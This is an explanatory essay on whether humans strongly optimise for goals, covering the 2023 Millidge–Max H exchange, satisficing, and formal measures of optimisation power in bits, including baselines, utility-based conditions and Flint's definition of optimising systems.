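# Do Humans Strongly Optimise for Goals? Basic Drives, Long-Term Aims and the Measurement of Optimisation Power

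## The claim that humans do not strongly optimise, and the reply

In the study of agency, to optimise is to act so that events turn out better, by one's own ranking, than they otherwise would have. Everyone does this a little, for example by taking an umbrella when the sky is grey. Writers on agency disagree about how strongly people optimise, and for what. Beren Millidge, who has studied both neuroscience and machine learning, wrote in the April 2023 essay *The Computational Anatomy of Human Values* that people do not seem to optimise very strongly for anything, except possibly basic drives such as hunger and thirst. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum that carried a copy of the essay, replied that founders, athletes and many others plainly do.

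### Six observations and a reply

Millidge was arguing against the idea that a human being is a utility maximiser, meaning an agent that scores every way the world might turn out and always picks the action with the highest expected score. Six observations, all supposedly obvious to anyone who watches people, count against it:

1. Outside the basic drives, nobody seems to optimise very strongly.
2. People are often unsure what they want out of life, a doubt that a utility maximiser never has.
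3. Their values contradict one another and shift with the situation.
4. They regularly act against the values they profess.
5. They change their values, sometimes drastically, after a conversation or a book, under social pressure, or on joining a new culture.
6. Most moral codes that people hold do not judge actions by their consequences. Consequentialism took thousands of years to invent, and almost nobody lives by it.

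Only the first item concerns how strongly people optimise. The others concern whether a person's aims fit on one fixed scale. Someone who at thirty wants to be rich and at forty wants to be a monk has no stable utility function, but may have worked very hard towards both aims. So a reader can accept wavering and inconsistency as evidence that humans are not utility maximisers, and still doubt that they optimise weakly.

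Millidge explains the list by proposing that nothing in the brain scores actions against a fixed utility function and that people learn mostly from reward. In this explanation, the body supplies plenty of reward for eating and staying safe, but once those needs are met, reward becomes sparse and culture fills the gap. Millidge warns at the start of the essay that it goes well beyond the science and is almost certainly wrong in many details.

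The commenter was Max H, a pseudonymous member who had read the forum for over a decade before posting there, and who lists the thread among their own in *A decade of lurking, a month of posting*. Max H granted that most of the six claims may fit average people today, but thought them false of smarter and more reflective people, now and in the future. Max H's examples of people who openly apply strong optimisation were startup founders, professional athletes, AI researchers and people who are dating. Dating is perhaps the most useful example, because it takes no unusual talent or career. Max H also wrote that most mundane human activity looks like fairly strong optimisation, aimed at normal, complicated human things. This is in tension with the concession about average people, since they do most of the mundane activity.

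Max H then pointed out that Millidge was spending a great deal of thought on steering humanity's future away from its default course. Max H hoped for an even larger change, in which the best future would rearrange most of the atoms in the part of the universe that humans could ever affect. Food and comfort mattered along the way as constraints on the problem, but Max H rejected the suggestion that caring about them made someone merely a seeker of "good enough". Max H named the goal as coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's phrase for what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

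This part is weaker evidence of how people behave than the example of the athletes. What an improved version of someone would do, with more knowledge, speed, time and energy, may show what that person values, but it doesn't show how strongly they optimise now.

Millidge conceded, or at least clarified, that humans do optimise for outcomes and that doing so is a crucial part of human intelligence. The claim was about the architecture of human choice: people rely mainly on learned rules that store the results of past experience, and only partly on comparing the predicted results of actions at the moment of decision, because full comparison takes too much computation in a complicated world. Millidge added that people differ in how strongly they optimise, but that even the most agentic humans are probably closer to the average human than to a true utility maximiser.

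That last claim is probably true but not very informative. If the far end of the scale is an agent that weighs every available action against one fixed function, then every human is far from it, as is anything else that thinks with finite resources. The founder and the founder's least ambitious neighbour can both be far from that maximiser and still differ greatly in how strongly they optimise. Nobody in the exchange proposed a unit for the scale, so "closer" can't be quantified.

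Max H raised a different objection, asking why it matters whether a hedge fund trader who beats the market or a chess grandmaster who beats an opponent does so by something like a search through possible moves or something like trained pattern recognition. It mattered to Millidge because the essay was about how values form, and because near-future AI systems might form theirs in a similar way. The distinction also matters apart from AI. A learned rule works best in situations like those it was learned from, so how a grandmaster chooses moves helps predict whether the same skill will carry over to a marriage or planning a pension.

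### Maximisers and satisficers

Both writers compared people with the utility maximiser, a model of an agent from economics and decision theory. Defining it requires a few terms. An outcome is a state of the world that an agent's actions may bring about. A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worse to better without showing how much better one is than the next. A utility function adds that information by giving each outcome a number.

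The difference matters as soon as there is risk. Suppose a patient may end up with full recovery, partial recovery or no change, and values these at 10, 6 and 0. A drug gives partial recovery for certain. An operation gives an even chance of full recovery or no change. The expected utility of each choice is the average of the numbers, weighted by their probabilities:

- operation: ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5
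- drug: 1 × 6 = 6

The patient should take the drug. If the value of partial recovery were 4 instead, the three outcomes would rank in the same order, but the operation would score higher than the drug, by 5 to 4, so a ranking alone can't settle the choice. The zero point and the size of the unit carry no information, because adding a constant to every value or multiplying every value by the same positive number never changes which choice scores highest. For example, multiplying the original numbers by 10 and adding 20 gives 120, 80 and 20, and the drug still scores higher than the operation, by 80 to 70.

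In general, write U(o) for the utility of outcome o, and P(o | a) for the probability of that outcome if the agent takes action a. The expected utility of the action is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. A maximiser always picks the action with the largest EU.

This definition does not require ambition. An agent whose utility function concerned only the neatness of one desk could maximise it perfectly and still spend most of its time idle. The agent imagined in the 2023 exchange is more ambitious. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Nate Soares imagines artificial agents chatting about whether humans are coherent enough to have clear goals, then remarks that no such chat would happen, because the agents would be "busy optimizing the universe". An Olympic rower looks idle beside such an agent, but the contrast comes as much from what the agent wants as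 from how it chooses.

Herbert Simon proposed the main alternative to the maximiser in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He criticised the "economic man" of traditional theory, who has stable preferences and enough skill in calculation to find the attainable option that ranks highest on them. Simon argued that real organisms simplify their picture of a situation to fit their capacity to compute, and that some of the limits a theorist might attribute to the environment lie within the organism itself. He replaced the maximum with an aspiration level, a payoff the chooser counts as satisfactory.

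A year later, Simon called this behaviour "satisficing" and concluded that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not, in general, optimise. He also described how a creature with several needs could look for a path that meets each need to a set level, without calculating how much warmth a given amount of water is worth. Such a creature can live sensibly without a single utility function, so the first of Millidge's six observations seems to descend from Simon's conclusion.

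Suppose two people are looking for a flat in a town with forty on offer. The satisficer wants a rent below a certain figure and a commute under half an hour, and signs for the sixth flat because it is the first to meet both conditions. The maximiser wants the best choice, all things considered, but need not view all forty, because viewings take time and good flats go quickly, and a careful maximiser would take both into account. Some economists conclude that satisficing is only optimal search with the drawbacks of searching included. Gigerenzer and others reject that reading, arguing that a person who cannot calculate which flat is best cannot calculate the best moment to stop looking either.

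Satisficers can optimise strongly, although Max H's refusal of the label suggests otherwise. Satisficing can work very well. In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) surveyed more than sixty years of research and found that it usually does worse than optimisation under risk, where the chooser knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, but can be highly effective under uncertainty, where the chooser does not. Starting a company looks much more like a choice under uncertainty. The aspiration level can also be high or low. A sprinter who will settle for any Olympic medal is a satisficer, and so is a diner who will settle for any sandwich.

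Sometimes a person's behaviour does not show whether they are satisficing or maximising. If every outcome at or above the aspiration level has a utility of 1, and every outcome below it has a utility of 0, then an action's expected utility is its chance of turning out satisfactory. Anyone who picks the option most likely to be good enough is therefore maximising a utility function, though a crude one. To tell the two types apart, an observer may have to find out how the person made the choice.

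In a later essay, Simon called behaviour substantively rational when it is suited to achieving given goals within given limits, and contrasted this with procedural rationality, which concerns the process of choosing. The two sides of the 2023 exchange differ in much the same way, since Max H focuses on the grandmaster's win and Millidge on the grandmaster's thinking.

### A doctor at work and at home

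A hospital doctor might be devoted to her patients. When the scanner has no free slot, she rings another hospital. She stays two hours after her shift to find out why a blood result makes no sense, and she has twice got a department rule changed by complaining persistently. Then she goes home, cooks, and watches television. She has never thought to ask whether her spare money, or a post in another country, would save more lives than her present work does.

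Someone on Max H's side can point to the telephone calls and the late evenings as evidence that she clearly does strongly optimise. Someone on Millidge's side can answer that she doesn't, because an agent maximising the number of lives saved would have compared the ward with the alternatives long ago, and because much of her skill consists of trained habits that switch on when she enters the hospital. The two could agree on every fact about her and still disagree about whether she strongly optimises.

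A claim that somebody strongly optimises means little unless the speaker names the goal before looking at where that person's effort stops. Otherwise, an observer can redefine the goal to exclude whatever the person neglects, and everybody then pursues their goals flawlessly. One could try to restore agreement this way in her case, by saying that perhaps she wants her own patients to recover and never wanted to save lives in general. Watching television at nine in the evening would then be no failure, since none of her patients needs her at that hour.

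### Three meanings of "strong"

The word also needs splitting, because the doctor's case runs together three properties that often occur apart.

One meaning is how unlikely the result was against a baseline, which is the chances of the various outcomes had the agent done nothing, acted at random or taken some default action. If a patient had a 1 in 8 chance of recovering untreated and recovers under a doctor's care, the result is worth three bits, one for each halving of probability. The figure depends on the baseline, though. If a competent colleague would have taken the case in the doctor's absence, her contribution may be close to zero. Max H relied on this meaning when describing Millidge as steering the future away from where it was already heading.

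Persistence is different from achieving improbable results. It depends on whether a person who is blocked keeps looking for other routes and drops methods that have stopped working. A founder whose third company has just failed and who is already pitching a fourth may have achieved nothing improbable, since most new companies fail, and still be more persistent than nearly anyone. An improbable result can also come without persistence, as when a wedding guest wins a raffle.

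Finally, scope is the range of situations, and the length of future, over which a person lets a goal guide their actions. The doctor's intense concern for life guides what they do in the hospital but not elsewhere. Scope can be very wide even when the other two are modest, as with someone who arranges their job, savings and friendships around a cause for forty years but barely advances it. Scope is widest for what Lukas Gloor calls a "life goal", an objective that a person values for its own sake and pursues strategically across their whole life.

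Given these meanings, the examples in Max H's reply support less than they first seem to. A professional athlete may score very high on improbable results and persistence, but the athlete's goal may shape training, diet and sleep for fifteen years without affecting how they vote or what they do at fifty. Dating usually shows persistence, but over a fairly short period. Only the hope of rearranging most of the reachable universe has the scope of Soares's imagined agents, and Max H described it as something they wanted, while admitting that others might doubt how hard Max H was working at it.

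Millidge's exception for basic drives also looks different. A well-paid office worker who eats lunch has achieved something that was nearly certain to happen anyway. The goal is then inactive for several hours, so its scope is small. Only persistence makes hunger look like strong optimisation, and this persistence becomes visible when someone takes the food away.

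## Measuring optimisation power in bits

The 2023 exchange used no unit for optimisation power, although one had been available for fifteen years. Yudkowsky sketched it in *Optimization* (2008) and set it out more fully in *Measuring Optimization Power* (October 2008). It is based on the fraction of possible outcomes that an agent would have liked at least as much as the one it got. The smaller that fraction, the greater the optimisation power, which is expressed in bits. This measures only how improbable a result was, not how persistently anyone pursued it.

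### From a ranking to a number

Suppose a letting agent has eight flats, and a tenant has ranked them from worst to best. The calculation takes four steps.

1. Find the flat the tenant ended up with, say the second best.
2. Count the flats the tenant likes at least as much, including that one. There are two.
3. Divide by the total number of flats, which gives 2/8, or 1/4.
4. Take the logarithm to base 2 and change its sign. Since 1/4 is 1 halved twice, the result is 2 bits.

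For any outcome x,

OP(x) = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as x ÷ number of all outcomes).

The best flat scores 3 bits and the worst scores 0. A solution scores log₂ 1,000,000, or about 19.9 bits, if only one random try in a million would do as well. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong quoted this example in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), where he asked whether anyone had a fully rigorous version of the measure.

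The second step counts every outcome at least as good as the one that occurred, because exact outcomes are nearly always improbable. Any particular string of thirty coin tosses, for example, has a chance of about one in a billion. Getting that string would count as 30 bits of optimisation for someone who wanted exactly that string, but zero for someone who didn't care which string came up. An observer who invents the ranking after seeing the string can therefore credit any coin with 30 bits. Yudkowsky raises this problem and proposes that crediting something with a goal should shorten the total description of what it is later observed to do, even when that total includes the description of the goal.

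Logarithms keep the numbers manageable and make the bits from independent achievements add up. A tenant who gets a flat in the top quarter (2 bits) and, separately, a job in the top eighth (3 bits) has achieved a 1-in-32 outcome, which is 5 bits.

Counting flats treats all eight as equally likely, which is rarely true. If the tenant's aunt owns the second-best flat and has all but promised it, moving in is no great feat. To allow for this, weight each outcome by its probability under the baseline. With p(y) for the baseline probability of outcome y,

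OP(x) = −log₂ Σ p(y),

where the sum runs over every y at least as good as x. If the tenant had a 90 per cent chance of one of the top two flats anyway, the aunt's flat is worth 0.15 bits instead of 2.

Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel used this form in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) and extended it from outcomes to actions. An action usually leaves several outcomes possible, so they take the average:

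OP(a) = Σ pₐ(x) × OP(x),

where pₐ(x) is the probability of outcome x if the agent takes action a. Go back to eight equally likely flats. If ringing the letting agent every morning gives the tenant an even chance of the best flat (3 bits) or the fourth best (1 bit), then ringing is worth 2 bits.

On this definition, doing nothing also scores above zero. A tenant who accepts a flat at random gets 3 bits one time in eight, 2 bits one time in eight and so on, for an average of 1.09 bits. Ringing every morning scores 2 bits, so the calls add only about 0.9. A single lucky result can exaggerate an agent's contribution much more, especially when the observer looks only at the winners among many attempts.

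### One founder against three baselines

Suppose a founder's company reaches a value of a billion pounds within ten years. The table uses invented probabilities to show how much the measurement in bits depends on the comparison.

| Baseline | Chance of doing at least as well (invented) | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| A random adult | 1 in 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits |
| A random funded start-up | 1 in 100 | 6.6 bits |
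| The same founder, making an average effort | 1 in 5 | 2.3 bits |

The founder is the same in every row, but the figure falls by 13.3 bits at the first step and another 4.3 at the second, leaving about an eighth of the original number.

Some of the first 13.3 bits reflect things the founder did, such as leaving a job, finding a partner and persuading investors, which the funded start-up baseline leaves out. But most adults have never tried to build a company, so comparing the founder with them also gives credit for having an unusual wish, as if everybody else had tried and failed. The next 4.3 bits cover whatever makes this founder's prospects better than those of other people with funding, such as talent, contacts, a good market or perhaps a rich family to fall back on. Only the last 2.3 bits isolate how hard the founder tried, and they are the hardest to estimate because we can't observe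 the same founder living through the same decade with half the effort.

The right baseline depends on the question. To measure how strongly the founder optimises, meaning how much effort and skill they apply, the last row is probably the best choice, perhaps together with part of the second. Measuring how much the founder changed the world requires another baseline, in which the founder never existed and a rival may well have built much the same company.

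Read literally, the 2008 definition compares the outcome with a random selection from everything possible, rather than with any of these. A commenter on Alex Altair's *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012) proposed a version for people that compares the outcome with what would happen if the signals a brain sends down the spinal cord were replaced with random ones. An advantage is that a paralysed person doesn't count as a weaker optimiser merely because "raise arm" isn't among the options. Altair disliked the proposal because random output tends to be destructive. A car with random controls lurches about and hits things, while a car with no driver just sits there, so a random baseline would count even staying still as optimisation.

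The score for making lunch also depends on the baseline. Random muscle movements would almost never assemble a cheese sandwich, so against that baseline, making one scores well above the founder's 19.9 bits. Against an ordinary working day, it scores close to zero. Yudkowsky noticed this gap between the formula and everyday judgement. People take a base level of human intelligence for granted, so they see a solution that is obvious to them as likely and give no credit for it, even if a chimpanzee would never find it.

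Part of the disagreement between Max H and Millidge may come from the choice of baseline. Max H's remark that most mundane activity looks like fairly strong optimisation is true if the baseline is random movement. Millidge's remark that people don't strongly optimise for much beyond basic drives could still be true if the baseline is an ordinary human day. Baselines don't explain the whole disagreement, since Millidge was also talking about how people choose, but neither remark has a definite meaning in bits without one.

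Picking a baseline is hard because, as Altair pointed out, "in the absence of" an agent could mean that its matter is gone, that the matter is there but inactive, or that the agent never existed. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) offers a more practical approach, which is to compare the agent with a reference agent in the same surroundings. The reference agent may do nothing, but it doesn't have to. The random funded start-up in the table is a reference agent.

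The 2024 post also shows that someone has to choose when to measure. A founder may have a billion-pound company in year ten and a bankrupt one in year twelve. A ranking of states doesn't let us average the good years with the bad, because ranks aren't quantities. A footnote in the post reports Altair's view that no averaging is needed, since the later state makes the earlier one irrelevant. That seems strange for a human life, because people value the good years partly for their own sake. Altair's partial answer is that if someone cares about having had those years, their memory of them is part of the final state and can count there.

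### What a ranking leaves out

Bits computed from a ranking don't measure how much better one outcome is than another. In the earlier example, a patient chooses between a drug that guarantees partial recovery and an operation with an even chance of full recovery or no change. The utilities are 10 for full recovery, 6 for partial recovery and 0 for no change. If the baseline is that all three outcomes are equally likely without treatment, full recovery is worth 1.58 bits, partial recovery 0.58 and no change 0.

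| Choice | Expected utility | Average bits |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 6 | 0.58 |
| No treatment | 5.3 | 0.72 |
| Operation | 5 | 0.79 |

The two columns rank the options in opposite orders. The operation leaves the patient worse off on average than no treatment, yet it gets the most bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel give a counterexample with the same structure in their second post, *Optimisation Measures* (2023). If partial recovery were worth 4 instead of 6, the operation would be the best choice and the drug the worst, but the bits would not change, because the outcomes would still be ranked in the same order.

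When the observer knows the utilities, Yudkowsky avoided this problem by calculating what share of all possible plans have at least as much expected utility as the chosen one, instead of averaging over outcomes. If the three choices above are the only plans, the drug scores 1.58 bits, no treatment 0.58 and the operation 0, which is the right order. However, the observer needs a list of every possible plan and good probabilities. As Yudkowsky warned in the earlier post, an observer whose probabilities are worse than the agent's will underestimate the agent. The sign of this would be that the agent keeps doing better than the observer expected.

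Altair described a related loss. Suppose two agents achieve equally good results, and each had a one in a thousand chance of doing at least that well. The outcomes the first agent missed were only slightly better, while some that the second missed were enormously better. They score the same, although the first seems more impressive. Armstrong similarly objected that the number measures how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is, since a solution might take ten thousand more bits to find than the human one and be barely better.

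A reply under Armstrong's post argues that the fault lies in the problem being solved, not in the measure. If half of all solutions already achieve 99 per cent of the possible value, one bit is enough to reach them, and a hundred further bits can add at most one per cent. Elite sprinting fits this description, since a vast amount of selection and training separates runners by hundredths of a second. Whether those hundredths matter depends on their utilities, which are lost when outcomes are only ranked.

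MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to include the utilities in the measure again. Such a measure must not depend on the utilities' arbitrary zero point and unit, so they measured each utility from that of the worst outcome. They then calculated the fraction of the baseline's expected utility, measured this way, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, and took its negative logarithm as before. For the patient, full recovery supplies 10 of the 16 points available across the three equally likely outcomes, so it scores −log₂(10/16), or 0.68 bits.

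The score changes if we add to the list an outcome worth −1,000 that has no chance of happening. Measured from the new floor, the three real outcomes are worth 1,010, 1,006 and 1,000. Full recovery now supplies almost exactly a third of the total, so its score rises to 1.58 bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel write that such an addition can make the score arbitrarily low, but with their formula it rises towards the score given by the original ranking measure, and the utilities stop mattering. They are still right to reject the utility-based measure, since an impossible disaster shouldn't affect how much credit anyone gets for a recovery.

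### Utility as description length

John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) links utility to bits in a different way. Morse code gives the common letter "e" a single dot and the rare "q" four symbols, which keeps the average message short. In general, the code with the shortest average message uses −log₂ q(x) bits for an outcome of probability q(x). Wentworth imagines a code based on a model in which there is probably a house on a certain plot. Under this code, a world with a finished house has a shorter description than a world with piles of timber, so building the house shortens the description of the world.

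Any utility function can produce such a code. Set

q(x) = 2^u(x) ÷ Σ 2^u(y),

where the sum over all outcomes y makes the probabilities add up to 1. The code length for x is then a constant minus u(x). Maximising expected utility and minimising expected code length become the same task. Wentworth goes on to split the expected length into two parts, one for how unpredictable the world is and one for how far its probabilities lie from those of the model. An agent that can't reduce the unpredictability can only make the world look more like the model, which is an attractive picture of what having a goal amounts to.

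Wentworth's conversion of utilities into code lengths doesn't supply a unit of optimisation strength. If three outcomes have utilities 2, 1 and 0, their code lengths are about 0.8, 1.8 and 2.8 bits, and each step up saves one bit. Multiplying the utilities by ten leaves every preference unchanged, but each step up then saves ten bits. Two people with identical preferences and identical lives could therefore differ tenfold in bits because their utilities were written on different scales. Wentworth acknowledges that one utility function yields a family of models, one for each positive multiplier. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel conclude that extra "bits" here are just extra units of utility under another name.

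### Conditions that a measure should meet

After these failures, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel listed what they wanted. Their measure takes in the baseline probabilities, the probabilities once the agent acts, and a utility function. It should satisfy:

1. Continuity. Slight changes in the probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly.
2. Invariance under positive scaling. Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number changes nothing.
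3. Invariance under translation. Adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing.
4. Zero for unchanged expected utility. An action that leaves expected utility at its baseline level scores 0.
5. Strict monotonicity. Of two actions, the one with the higher expected utility scores higher.
6. Convex-linearity. If an agent tosses a coin to decide between two actions, the score is the average of the two actions' scores, and likewise for other odds.
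7. Interesting and not weird. This last one is informal. The measure should offer more than expected utility already does, and oddities such as an impossible disaster shouldn't upset it.

The original ranking measure fails the first, fourth and fifth. The table for the patient shows two of these failures, since giving no treatment scores 0.72 bits and the worst choice scores highest.

Their proof shows how little room the first six conditions leave. By convex-linearity, an action's score is an average of numbers attached to the single outcomes. By strict monotonicity, those averages must put every possible lottery over outcomes in the same order as expected utility does. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who put expected utility on a formal footing in the 1940s, had shown that two sets of numbers can agree in this way only if one is the other times a positive number, plus a constant.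 So the numbers attached to outcomes are the utilities again, rescaled. The zero condition fixes the constant, which leaves

OP = k × (expected utility after acting − expected utility under the baseline).

The multiplier k is positive and may depend on the baseline and the utility function. For example, under the scaling condition, doubling all the utilities halves k.

The proof shows that the six formal conditions force the measure to be a rescaled gain in expected utility, which clashes with the informal wish for something more interesting. This is a bit weaker than how MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel introduce the result, as showing that the conditions can't all hold at once. Some clever choice of k might still be illuminating, so they call the result moderately strong evidence against satisfying the whole list.

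The six formal conditions contradict one another in one corner case. If all of an agent's utilities shrink towards zero, the agent's score stays constant by the scaling condition, but by continuity it must approach the score of an agent indifferent to everything, which is zero. Every agent would then score zero, which violates strict monotonicity. Excluding wholly indifferent agents removes the contradiction and probably leaves out no case of interest.

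An uninteresting measure might work well for comparing people. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested counting how many standard deviations an agent improves on the baseline, where the standard deviation measures how widely the baseline's utilities are spread. The patient's drug then scores +0.16 and the operation −0.08, so the harmful choice finally gets a negative number. An impossible disaster doesn't affect the scores because it adds nothing to the spread. The commenter also advised giving up on bits if the measure is to take utilities into account.

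Altair's 2012 attempt dropped a different condition. Altair wanted steady optimisation to mean exponential growth, so tentatively measured it as the growth rate of expected utility. But a growth rate is only meaningful if the scale has a true zero. A rise from 10 to 12 is 20 per cent, but if someone adds 90 to every utility, the same rise becomes 2 per cent. Altair suggested that having no resources might be a natural zero, since an agent without resources can't do anything. That looks doubtful for people, because many would rather be penniless than in constant pain.

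Scott Garrabrant's proposal, which *Optimisation Measures* describes as interesting and not obviously weird, relaxes convex-linearity. It begins with disturbance, meaning how far an action moves the probabilities from the baseline regardless of whether anyone likes the change. The score is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least as much expected utility. An agent that turns everything upside down for a modest gain gets credit only for the modest gain. The proposal uses a standard distance between probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

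D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) × log₂ (p(x) ÷ q(x)).

Suppose a candidate has a 1 in 8 chance of getting a job, and thorough preparation would raise it to 7 in 8. Preparing scores 2.1 bits. If she tosses a coin to decide whether to prepare, her overall chance is 1 in 2, and the score is 0.46 bits. Convex-linearity would require a score of 1.05, the average of 2.1 for preparing and 0 for not preparing. The proposal would also give an infinite score to an action that made the job certain, because of the direction in which it compares the two distributions. This is not mentioned in its presentation.

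Without convex-linearity, a measure cannot score single outcomes. Garrabrant's measure scores how far the founder's conduct shifted the odds, but it gives no number of bits for the billion-pound company itself. That may be an improvement. A wedding guest who wins a raffle with a 1 in 64 chance gets 6 bits from the 2008 formula, but Garrabrant's measure gives zero if the guest did nothing to improve those odds.

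### Easy targets, contented people and resources

Making the score follow expected utility has its own drawback. A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* imagined someone who wants money and could either rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it, or take a menial job that pays more. Strict monotonicity gives the robbery the lower score, though it is surely harder to pull off. One reply was that perhaps only useful optimisation deserves credit. Both intuitions seem reasonable, but a single number probably can't reflect both.

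The ranking measure doesn't measure difficulty either. Localdeity, a commenter on Wentworth's post, compared typing a hundred digits of one's choice with becoming a trillionaire. The digits are one possibility among 10^100, or 332 bits. A fortune of exactly a trillion dollars, out of all the whole-dollar amounts up to that, is about 40 bits. Nearly anyone can type the digits in a minute. A commenter on Armstrong's post made a similar complaint, comparing simple arithmetic with the problem of finding values that make a long logical formula true. The two problems can be set up so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, although the second may take far more work.

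localdeity then offered a case with the difficulty in plain sight. A wall has ten rows of ten cubbyholes, and someone must place ten heavy rocks in it. Filling the bottom row and filling the top row are each one arrangement out of about 17 trillion, or 44 bits, but the top row takes far more lifting. Wentworth replied that energy is limited and has other uses, so the calculation should cover the rest of the world too, where the energy spent on lifting could have done some good. localdeity wasn't persuaded. For the same effort, a person could turn one huge die to a chosen face or a thousand small ones, and the small dice would score a thousand times as many bits.

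Wentworth's reply is right about the rocks, since a full account of someone's preferences would include their dislike of tired arms. But bits still don't measure effort. The typist's figure of 332 bits assumes a baseline of random typing, and it falls to about zero if the baseline is a person who has already decided to type those digits.

Contented people can also get implausibly high scores. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* was reluctant to credit great optimisation power to someone who is maximally happy watching television at home all the time. If one counts possible states of the world, this person gets the maximum score because they prefer no other state to their own. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened anyway mostly solves the problem. The viewer would have been watching television regardless, so they score near zero, while a refugee who after four years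 manages to watch television safely at home would score highly.

The baseline can't reveal abilities that the viewer has no reason to use. Someone who would be content with half of all likely outcomes can never score more than one bit, however capable they are, and satisficers in general face the same kind of limit. Suppose eight equally matched sprinters run a final. A runner who cares only about gold and wins it has hit a 1-in-8 target, which scores 3 bits. If she would have been just as happy with any medal, the target was 3 in 8, and the same win scores only 1.4 bits. Wentworth regards this as a virtue of counting in bits, because easily satisfied preferences take little optimising and satisfying them places little burden on other people. But it is a rather odd way to judge athletes, because two runners with the same training and the same performance can get different scores.

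A count of bits also leaves out the resources used. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* asked how the quantity differed from wealth and power, which also let people reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky answered that raw bits weren't meant to measure intelligence, and he had already suggested in *Optimization* dividing the bits by the resources used. Without some such correction, trying every possibility and keeping the best one would rank as the best method.

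Armstrong defended the uncorrected measure against this point in 2012, arguing that limited resources already affect the score because a slow searcher who runs out of time achieves nothing and scores nothing. That works if the score describes a system together with its equipment and deadline. An heir's score then describes the heir together with the inheritance. Dividing the score by resources doesn't help much, because it isn't clear whether to divide by pounds, hours or employees. It seems better to include the resources in the baseline and ask how often other people with the same inheritance would have done as well.

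The vocabulary adds some confusion, because Dovetail's *Optimization*, a reference page from a group that studies the theory of agents, uses "optimization power" to mean optimisation per unit of time, as power in physics is energy per unit of time. By that definition, if two founders reach the same result against the same odds, one in ten years and the other in twenty, the slower founder has half the power.

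### Whether the baseline is a fact or a belief

All these numbers depend on probabilities, which can describe somebody's knowledge. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker objected that this makes optimisation disappear once someone understands the system well enough. A programmer who writes a search algorithm and knows exactly where it will end up isn't surprised by the result, so the algorithm would seem to stop being an optimiser just because its author understands it.

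Altair replied that the measure depends on how surprising the outcome would be if no optimiser were present. The programmer can know that the algorithm is there and still work out how unlikely its result would be without it. Baker then argued that a definition of optimisation based on anyone's expectations seems no more fundamental than a definition of atoms based on them. Altair answered that optimisation happens when the state of a system moves up an ordering, and that the bits measure how much optimisation there is without defining it, as length measures an object without defining what an object is.

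Another reply in the thread used the example of a tidying robot. Its builder thinks that an untidy room, left alone, has a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy later. The robot tidies the room, which counts as 11 bits of optimisation. Learning more about the robot doesn't change this score, but learning more about the room might. The score rises if the builder becomes more confident that the room would have stayed untidy. Someone who would rather not reason about imaginary worlds can instead set up the same mess with and without the robot and record what happens.

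Altair's answer deals with the programmer but only partly resolves Baker's worry. Two well-informed people can agree on everything the founder did but disagree about what would have happened otherwise, and so assign different numbers of bits. In the room experiment, once somebody has specified the alternative as "same room, no robot", the chance of a tidy room is a factual question. But choosing that alternative over a room with a cheaper robot or a teenager in it depends on what one wants to know.

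The same dependence limits what a high score can prove. Yudkowsky intended the measure for use in Bayesian reasoning, where a very improbable result is strong evidence that something was optimising for it. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) objects that this is just ordinary inference applied to a vague notion of optimisation. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* points out that a result can be improbable without an optimiser and even more improbable with one. If every optimiser of the suspected kind would have managed at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that none was present, even though chance would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 tries.

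## Telling pursuit of a goal apart from success

Suppose Ana and Ben each want to publish a novel. Ana works at it for six years. When agents turn down her first draft, she rewrites it, and when they turn down the second, she joins a workshop and starts a different book. She never finds a publisher. Ben writes one draft, loses interest and leaves it on a train, where an editor finds it and publishes it. If a first manuscript has a 1 in 500 chance of publication (an invented figure), Ben's result scores 9 bits of optimisation power and Ana's scores zero.

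Measuring how far each of them shifted the odds would be fairer to Ana, but it would still mix up how hard she tries with how well she writes. Goal-directedness is how much pursuing a goal explains someone's behaviour, whether or not they reach it. Researchers have proposed several accounts of goal-directedness and related ideas, mostly with AI systems in mind. Ana does well on some and badly on others.

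### Reaching a target despite disturbance

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defines an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move from any of a large set of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, and that keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. The definition covers a whole system, such as builders together with their bricks, and doesn't require a separate part that does the optimising.

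Flint's simplest example is a short program that finds the square root of two by starting from a guess of 1 and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce the error. If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, it still ends up at 1.414. With the program as printed, a negative number leads to −1.414 and a number such as 100 makes the guesses diverge, although Flint writes as if any number would work. These failures support Flint's broader point that every such system has a limit beyond which it stops recovering.

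If an intruder knocks down a wall on a building site overnight, the builders put it up again the next day. If someone nudges a billiard ball while all the balls are moving, they come to rest in different places than they otherwise would have. A satellite pushed out of its orbit stays in the new one. By Flint's definition, only the builders and their site are an optimising system, because only they recover from the disturbance.

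The definition also allows for degrees of optimisation. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley will recover from a push, but a fence will stop it. A robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over the fence. Flint counts the valley with the robot as the stronger optimising system because it withstands more kinds of disturbance. Yudkowsky instead measures optimisation by how improbable the final state was.

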